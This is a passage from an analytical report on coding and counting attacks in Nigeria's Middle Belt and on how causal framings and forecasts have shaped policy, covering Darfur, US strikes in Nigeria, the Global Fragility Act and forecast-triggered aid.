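Coders could record several possible motives for an attack, with the source and date of each claim. An entry for Yelwata could include the president's mention of reprisals, the governor's claim of terrorism and the accusation that attackers were taking farmers' land. Listing all three would be more informative than choosing one, but counting the claims wouldn't show which was right. Ten newspapers may repeat the same official statement, and if the count decided the motive, politicians would have another reason to promote their preferred explanation.

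Coders could record what attackers did more easily than why they did it. They could note whether attackers stole cattle, demanded ransom, asked captives about their religion or stayed to occupy the fields. Each detail can count for or against a motive, and witnesses can often confirm it. Some evidence appears only later, so coders would have to return to old events. International Christian Concern's *Fulani extremists kill 25 Christians after Nigerian army ignores early warnings* (2026) reports that prosecutors have filed terrorism-related charges against nine people over Yelwata. Trial testimony could reveal more about the attackers' aims than the first news reports did, and UCDP's rules allow coders to use court records published years after an event.

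Coders should also record how sure they are. IIRF's *Amidst competing narratives in Nigeria, good research is critical* describes this as the policy for its own incident database, whose coders are not supposed to infer motives without evidence. Petri and Bainbridge say those coders try to complete at least 36 variables for each incident, many of them mandatory. Mandatory fields can encourage guessing. In one example, gunmen abducted "more than 70" travellers in Kaduna, and Petri and Bainbridge's reports give exactly 35 Christians and 35 Muslims. Those figures look more like an estimate than a count, and a note on their certainty would help readers judge them.

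Having two people code each event independently would expose some of the guesswork. Suppose each labels seven of 100 attacks as religious, but they agree on only four of those. Their 94% overall agreement would hide the fact that they disagree about six of the ten attacks that at least one of them labeled religious.

At half an hour each, reviewing the 11,862 attacks on civilians that ACLED recorded in Nigeria from January 2020 to late 2025 would take one person about 5,900 hours, or more than three years. Having two coders review every attack would double the hours. A quicker option would be to review a random sample and publish the error rates.

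Researchers could also compare separate lists of attacks to estimate how many are missing from both. If one list has A attacks, another has B, and C appear on both, the estimated total is

N = A × B / C

If newspapers report 60 attacks in a district, a network of local monitors reports 50, and 30 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 100. The lists contain 80 different attacks between them, so about 20 are missing from both. This assumes that an attack on one list is no more likely than any other to appear on the second. If newspapers get many of their stories from the monitors, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

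Matching the lists also requires care. Human Rights Watch dates the Yelwata attack to 14 June instead of 13 June, and UCDP's Nigeria page spells the village "Yerewata", so a program that required exact matches could count the attack twice. Matching is even harder when a network keeps its sources secret to protect them, as ORFA does.

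## How causal framings affect policy

A doubtful figure or a misread forecast does harm when officials act on it, but their reasons for acting are often hard to trace. To show that a figure influenced a decision, a researcher needs evidence that officials used it and some reason to think they would have decided differently without it. Politicians also look for figures to support what they already want to do, so a death toll that a politician quoted shortly before an airstrike may not have influenced the decision to strike.

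In two of the best-known cases, the UN secretary-general's account of Darfur relied on rainfall statistics and recent history, and the American campaign over Nigeria relied on death counts. Neither involved a forecasting model. Models have a clearer role in a US law on fragile states and in plans to release aid money early.

### Darfur and the climate account

On 16 June 2007 Ban Ki-moon, then the UN secretary-general, published "A Climate Culprit in Darfur" in the Washington Post. Government forces and the Janjaweed militia had been attacking villages in Darfur since 2003. Ban wrote that the conflict "began as an ecological crisis, arising at least in part from climate change". In this account, farmers had once let herders cross their land and share their wells. Rainfall fell by about 40% from the early 1980s, farmers fenced their land, and the two groups began to fight. Ban thought a lasting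 peace would require economic development, including better irrigation and water storage.

Alex de Waal, a Sudan specialist, replied the same month that a drier climate changes how people make a living, and that this leads to disputes. But local institutions can settle such disputes peacefully, and he blamed bad government and the region's militarisation for turning them into massacres. In August 2007 the political scientist Idean Salehyan argued in Foreign Policy that climate explanations shift the blame for wars away from oppressive governments. In Darfur that meant the government in Khartoum, which had armed the Janjaweed.

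The rainfall claim was also weak. Michael Kevane and Leslie Gray reported in 2008 that rainfall in Darfur had shown no downward trend in the 30 years before the war. The big drop around 1970 may well have contributed to old quarrels over land, but it can't explain why mass killing began in 2003.

It is much harder to show that Ban's article took pressure off Khartoum. Sudan had agreed to a joint UN and African Union force a few days before the article appeared, and six weeks afterwards the Security Council authorised about 26,000 soldiers and police. The force deployed slowly, partly because Khartoum obstructed it and partly because other governments didn't supply helicopters. The International Criminal Court had already issued warrants for a Sudanese minister and a Janjaweed leader that spring, and in 2009 it issued one for President Omar al-Bashir. The UN did not visibly replace peacekeeping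 and prosecution with irrigation, though governments might have pushed Khartoum harder if nobody had mentioned the climate.

### Nigerian death totals in Washington

In the Nigerian case, how death tolls first reached US politicians is well documented. Senator Ted Cruz introduced a bill on 9 September 2025 to designate Nigeria over religious freedom violations and impose sanctions on officials who "facilitate jihadist violence". According to PISM's *Nigeria responds to US accusations of a "Christian genocide"*, Cruz cited Intersociety, the small Nigerian group that reports the largest death tolls, for the claim that jihadists had killed more than 52,000 Christians since 2009. BBC's *Are Christians being persecuted in Nigeria as Trump claims?* also traced most of the articles Cruz's office offered as evidence to Intersociety. Representative Riley Moore repeated the group's figure of 7,000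 Christian deaths in 2025.

A White House official told the BBC that President Donald Trump's figure of 3,100 Christian deaths came from Open Doors, a charity that studies the persecution of Christians. Open Doors also counted 2,320 Muslim deaths over the same 12 months, which Trump's figure did not include.

The New York Times' *The Screwdriver Salesman Behind Trump's Airstrikes in Nigeria* (2026) went further and described Trump as "armed with" the ideas of Intersociety's founder, Emeka Umeagbalasi. The article shows that three Republican lawmakers had cited Umeagbalasi. But ICIR, a Nigerian investigative newsroom, objects in *Did Onitsha screwdriver trader really influence US military strike in Nigeria?* that the Times identified no intelligence briefing, memo or official connecting Intersociety's work to the decision to strike.

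ICIR also points out that American evangelical and conservative groups had lobbied over Nigeria for more than a decade. Trump's first administration had already designated the country, and Joe Biden's reversed the decision. Separatists from south-eastern Nigeria were lobbying too. One separatist group told the BBC that it had hired firms in Washington and met US officials, including Cruz, who declined to comment. With so many groups lobbying for the same thing, the US government might have made the same decisions even if Intersociety had never published a total. Intersociety's figures clearly influenced what some lawmakers said, but their influence on the president is unproven.

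On 31 October 2025 Trump announced that Nigeria was a "country of particular concern", a label US law reserves for governments that commit or tolerate particularly severe violations of religious freedom. A death toll can't establish that a government did either, because the same number of Christians could be killed whether officials ignored the violence or made a serious effort to prevent it. Nigeria's government rejected the designation and blamed misinformation and faulty data.

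Trump soon added a threat that the United States would stop all aid and might go into Nigeria "guns-a-blazing", as quoted in *Fact Check* (2025) by the British aid charity HART.

### The December strikes and what followed

On 25 December 2025 a US Navy ship fired 16 Tomahawk missiles, worth about $32 million, at sites in Sokoto State in north-west Nigeria. Trump said the strikes were against Islamic State fighters who had been killing innocent Christians. In The Conversation's *Trump's framing of Nigeria insurgency as a war on Christians*, the political scientist Aili Mari Tripp identifies the target as a small jihadist group called Lakurawa. But 85% of incidents involving Islamist fighters in 2025 took place in the north-east, according to ACLED figures that Tripp cites.

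The attacks on Christian farming villages were in yet another area. Makurdi, in Benue State, is about 700 km from the city of Sokoto. In Foreign Policy's *Trump's Claims About Nigeria Strikes Don't Hold Up* (2026), ACLED's Ladd Serwat said the organisation had found no verifiable casualties from the strikes.

The missiles did not go where most of the violence was, so the strikes are hard to justify as protection for the people in whose name Trump ordered them. This doesn't prove that the religious framing led the United States to choose a poor target, because Nigeria's government described the strikes as part of existing counter-terrorism cooperation, and the two governments may have had intelligence they didn't publish.

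Later operations were closer to the insurgency. allAfrica's *U.S., Nigeria Say Joint Operations Killed More Than 200 Boko Haram, ISWAP* (2026) reported that the two militaries claimed to have killed more than 200 fighters in the north-east. By July the United States had withdrawn most of the troops it sent for a recent operation and was supplying intelligence at Nigeria's request, according to Reuters' *US withdrew forces from Nigeria after operation against ISIS, AFRICOM chief says* (2026).

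The U.S. and Nigerian governments held talks about the Middle Belt. They had set up a joint working group on the designation, and its three priorities in August were protecting Christian communities in the Middle Belt, holding attackers to account, and military cooperation, according to the U.S. State Department's *U.S. and Nigeria Hold Talks to Protect Christian Communities* (2026).

Three months later, US officials gave Congress a mixed account of the results. According to *US officials say violence against Christians in Nigeria remains a key concern*, a 2026 article in The Straits Times, Assistant Secretary of State Riley Barnes said that Nigeria had hired police, deployed forest guards and made more arrests since the designation, but that Christians in the Middle Belt were no safer. Moore argued for keeping the designation because Nigeria had not done enough. The same facts could support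 the opposite conclusion, that the designation had led to more policing without making Christians safer. One year with no comparison can't settle which is right, since the violence might have been worse without the new police.

In *The Next Congress Should Scrutinize the U.S.-Nigeria Security Partnership*, Ewang (2026) reports from meetings in Washington that congressional staff and diplomats increasingly recognise that Nigeria's violence has several causes. Ewang is more worried about the military response. In April 2026 a Nigerian airstrike on what the authorities called a jihadist supply hub hit a market in the north-east, and local sources reported up to 200 deaths. Less than a month later a strike aimed at bandits reportedly killed more than 100 people at another market, in the north-west, though the military disputes this. Nigerian airstrikes have reportedly been killing civilians since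 at least 2017, so these deaths should not be blamed on the American campaign. But if Washington treats the whole crisis as a war on jihadists, it is likely to supply more of the kind of help that makes such strikes possible.

Tripp also warns that talk of a war on Christians could undo the work of groups such as the Women of Faith Peacebuilding Network, which brings together more than 10,000 Christian and Muslim women. Women in Maiduguri told Tripp that the insurgency had brought the two communities closer. But the only interview Tripp dates is from January 2024, long before the American campaign, so it shows what people could lose rather than any damage so far.

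### The complaint about "clashes"

Many people in the Middle Belt have the opposite worry, that outsiders talk about climate and "farmer-herder clashes" to avoid saying that one side is attacking the other. The word "clash" suggests that both groups chose to fight. An official who accepts that description will probably arrange talks, while one who sees an attack on sleeping villagers is more likely to think first of police and arrests.

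James Ayatse, the traditional leader of the Tiv people in Benue, rejected the farmer-herder explanation in June 2025, the month of the Yelwata massacre and of President Tinubu's call for talks. He called the violence a "genocidal invasion and land-grabbing campaign", according to DW's *Nigeria: 'Christian genocide' or a crisis of narratives?* (2025).

A climate framing can also be wrong about a particular attack. In June 2022 gunmen killed about 40 people at a Catholic church in Owo, in south-western Nigeria. Ireland's president, Michael D. Higgins, condemned the attack but warned against scapegoating herding peoples, whom he called victims of climate change. The local bishop, Jude Arogundade, replied that any connection with climate was far-fetched. In 2025 Nigerian prosecutors charged five men they accused of belonging to the Somali jihadist group al-Shabaab.

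The word fits better elsewhere. Karimatu Aminu, a widow, told DW that when people burn Fulani houses one day, others burn Christian houses the next, and that both sides are losing people and homes. Mediation makes sense in a place like that, but much less sense where strangers attack at night and leave before morning. Using a single label for the whole Middle Belt hides this difference.

There seems to be no study of whether the label changes how much protection villages get. Police may stay away because a commander regards the violence as a local quarrel, or because they have no fuel. The American pressure is the nearest thing to a test. It put the religious account at the top of the agenda and Nigeria responded, but according to Barnes the villages were no safer. A better description of the violence probably won't help a village much if the state can't or won't send anyone.

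### A ranking in American law

Forecasts have their clearest legal role in the Global Fragility Act of 2019, which requires the president to choose priority countries for conflict prevention. According to the text on govinfo, the grounds for choosing include US national security interests and indicators of the "levels of violence or fragility" in a country. The Act names five published lists as examples of such indicators, including the Early Warning Project's ranking.

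Because the ranking covers only new mass killings, it doesn't quite measure what the act uses it for. A very violent country can have a lower risk of a new mass killing than a quiet one. A country's rank can also change for technical reasons. South Sudan's rank jumped after minor changes to the model, which could have made the country look like a new priority.

In practice, the ranking may have had little influence. Alliance for Peacebuilding's *Global Fragility Act* lists the places President Biden chose in April 2022: Haiti, Libya, Mozambique, Papua New Guinea, and a group of five coastal West African countries (Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Guinea and Togo). Only Guinea and Mozambique are in the top 30 of the 2025–26 ranking. Nine countries picked at random would include 1.6 of the top 30 on average. The comparison is rough, because Biden would have seen an earlier edition, but it gives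 no sign that he based his choice on the ranking.

Just Security reports that implementation of the law has since effectively halted, and links this to the dismantling of the US Agency for International Development and the State Department's conflict bureau. The *Global Fragility Reauthorization Act*, a bill from August 2025, would let the president add priority countries after sending Congress a report on the criteria used to select each one. This would be an improvement, because anyone could then check whether a forecast had influenced the selection.

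Lawmakers have praised the ranking in general terms. Senator Todd Young said such tools should help governments decide where to devote resources for "additional analysis, policy attention, and, ultimately, preventive action", which is close to how the Early Warning Project wants people to use the ranking. Praise at a launch event does not show that anyone moved money or diplomats afterwards.

India's fourth place in the 2025–26 assessment could easily have become a political accusation, since the model's inputs include discrimination and repression. The Wire reported the ranking prominently but included the project's disclaimer about causes, which uses population as an example. Large countries have had more mass killings, but a large population doesn't trigger them. The article quoted no Indian official, and there seems to be no public record of India or any other government making a decision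 because of the ranking.

### Forecasts that release money

Aid triggers, such as those planned for the early-action fund of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), are the clearest example of a use for forecasts that doesn't require knowing the cause of a conflict. *Turning risk into response*, from the Global Donor Platform for Rural Development, explains that the fund is needed because relief money usually takes weeks or months to arrive. The VIEWS team is developing a conflict index for the fund and working on a form of parametric insurance. Parametric insurance pays automatically when a measured quantity, here an index of conflict, crosses an agreed level, whereas ordinary insurance pays after somebody has assessed a loss.

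The decision can be written as a simple rule. If acting early costs C, and prevents a loss of L when fighting does come, then early action is worthwhile when

p × L > C

where p is the forecast probability of fighting. If storing food in advance costs $1 million and would prevent $4 million in losses, the agency should act whenever p is above 25%, whatever the cause of the fighting.

It matters which types of fighting the index counts. A fund that relied only on the current VIEWS forecasts of state-based deaths could miss a wave of attacks like the one on Yelwata, even as thousands of hungry people fled. A trigger can therefore treat victims of different types of violence differently, even if nobody chose that. For Nigeria, the index should also include other types of violence.

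Wagner and Jaime (2020) studied forecast-based aid in conflict settings and concluded that it has to be part of wider disaster planning. Causes also become relevant if the aid itself affects the fighting. An agency may not need to know why two communities are in conflict to buy grain, but it should know before deciding which of them will host the warehouse.

In its report to its funder, PRIO gave itself three out of five for helping assistance arrive earlier or go to the right people. Leaving the score blank would have been more honest, because the VIEWS team rarely learns how its existing forecasts are used. The FAO work would be easier to judge, because the forecasts would be used in a written rule that outsiders could examine.

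### Would officials act differently if a forecast named a cause?

A common worry is that officials who see drought listed among the factors in a conflict forecast will pay for wells, even if drought isn't causing the conflict. This is plausible, but no published experiment seems to have tested how officials respond to the same forecast with and without stated drivers.

The closest evidence is about how probabilities are presented. In 2017 Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser published survey experiments in which national security professionals considered proposed actions. Those given probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions, and more interested in gathering further information, than those given them in words. Presentation can therefore change what experienced officials want to do, but it is unknown whether a list of drivers would make them more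 careful or more confident.

An inexpensive experiment, not yet run, could test whether naming a model's main predictor changes how officials spend aid. Researchers could give 400 aid officials the same forecast for an invented district, a 30% risk of deadly attacks, and ask them to divide a budget among wells, police, mediation and food stocks. Half would also be told that rainfall contributed most to the model's estimate. If 42% of that group gave wells the largest share, compared with 30% of the others, chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. A third version could add the usual disclaimer that the model is not causal, to test whether this warning, which many forecasters rely on, affects the officials' choices.

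### When a forecast changes the outcome

Conflict forecasts, unlike weather forecasts, can affect what they predict. Hegre of VIEWS told PRIO that diplomacy, peacebuilding and humanitarian action can all change the course of a conflict. A model later trained on the changed outcomes can learn the wrong relationships.

Suppose a group of districts has a 30% yearly risk of attack, and police patrols cut it to 15%. The government sends patrols whenever the forecast is at least 25%. Each year the forecasters retrain their model on the previous year's attacks, with no record of where the patrols went.

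| Year | Forecast | Patrols | Districts attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | Yes | 15% |
| 2 | 15% | No | 30% |
| 3 | 30% | Yes | 15% |
| 4 | 15% | No | 30% |

The forecast is wrong every year, and wrong in the worst direction in years 2 and 4. Training on a longer history only delays the problem. If the model averages these years with ten earlier ones at 30%, the government will keep the patrols for six years, then withdraw them when the forecast drops below 25%.

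Computer scientists call this performative prediction, and they look for a forecast that remains correct after people have reacted to it. None exists in the example above, because any forecast of 25% or more leads to a rate of 15% and any lower one leads to 30%. If the government instead adjusts the number of patrols smoothly, there may be one. Say every percentage point of forecast risk leads to enough patrols to cut the actual risk by half a point. A stable forecast f then has to satisfy

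f = 30 − 0.5f

which gives 20%. A forecast of 20% would now come true year after year. But it would describe the districts as they are with patrols, and a finance minister who took it as proof that the danger had passed would be making a serious mistake.

Military action can also raise the number of recorded deaths. The joint operations of 2026 were battles between a government and insurgents, so if UCDP records the 200 or more reported deaths, they will count as state-based violence in the north-east, and a model trained on them may raise its forecast for the area. Because UCDP leaves out the army's clashes with bandits, the deaths in the north-eastern market strike could raise the next forecast while those in the north-western one don't.

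These loops can also distort ideas about causes. If aid agencies respond to drought warnings with food and mediation, and the help works, drought will appear less dangerous in later data than it is. If they ignore warnings about land disputes, land will look more dangerous by comparison. Forecasters could correct for some of this distortion if governments and agencies told them what they did after each warning, and when.

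The problem is probably small for most systems now, because there is little sign that governments act on forecasts often enough to change national death tolls. The problem would become large if automatic triggers spread, and forecasters would need the records most then.

### Disclaimers, field assessments and local warnings

The disclaimers about causes that come with the main systems take little effort to write and are easily left out, as the publicity for the Water, Peace and Security tool showed.

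Follow-up assessment is a stronger safeguard, because it requires someone to find out why a place is at risk. Landau's *How to Use The Early Warning Project's Statistical Risk Assessment* tells users to look at four kinds of country: those at the top, those that rank high year after year, those whose rank has changed a lot, and those whose rank is surprising. It provides questions for each kind, such as why the model and the experts disagree about a surprising rank. Indonesia ranked 14th in 2023–24, which looked odd for a large democracy, but country experts pointed to rising violence between the government and supporters of independence in Papua. The museum had already published a separate study of that region.

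This sensible procedure avoids using the ranking to answer questions beyond its scope, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will act. Sudan had consistently been among the project's 15 highest-risk countries before war broke out in April 2023. Lawrence Woocher, the research director at the museum's genocide prevention centre, told readers of the latest assessment that earlier warnings had "simply not prompted enough early action".

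Community reporting can warn of conflict and identify its cause. In *Strengthening Early Warning Systems Through Community Evidence*, Smith describes projects that the peacebuilding organisation Search for Common Ground ran in three countries. In one northern Nigerian state, local reporters noticed that herders were grazing cattle at night, often with only boys in charge. The animals trampled crops, nobody compensated the farmers, and revenge attacks followed. Traditional leaders then negotiated compensation and banned both night grazing and unsupervised young herders. The reporters had identified a cause that satellites and national indices would have missed and that local people could address.

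The evidence that such projects reduce violence is weaker. In camps for displaced people in South Sudan, observers with smartphones filled in a short form every week, and the share of residents who felt safe walking alone rose from 60% to 92% over the project. There are no figures from similar camps without observers, so it is impossible to know how much of the rise the project caused. In coastal Kenya, monitors and mediators dealt with almost 300 local conflicts around the 2022 election, most of which might have ended peacefully anyway. All of these figures come from the organisation's own programmes.

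International forecasters have done little to connect their models to such networks. PRIO rated the involvement of local and national actors in VIEWS at two out of five. Participants discussed the problem at a conference that the VIEWS team co-hosted in Stockholm in June 2026. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Turning Warnings into Action, and Action into Peace* lists among its harder questions whom early-warning systems ultimately serve and belong to.

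Accurate local warnings can fail to prevent an attack if the security forces do not act on them. Smith reports that villagers in Nasarawa State, in the Middle Belt, recognised the signs of a coming attack and asked the police to send officers, but the police ignored them and the attack went ahead. International Christian Concern made a similar complaint about the army in 2026, after gunmen killed 25 Christians. Neither case shows how many other warnings the security forces had received that week, or how many of those were false alarms. A public log of warnings and responses would show whether the security forces ignore some communities more than others, as people on both sides of the religious argument suspect.

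When the authorities dismiss villagers' warnings, Smith writes, the villagers look for other ways to defend themselves. In the Middle Belt that can mean buying guns, and the next attack may then become a clash between two armed sides.
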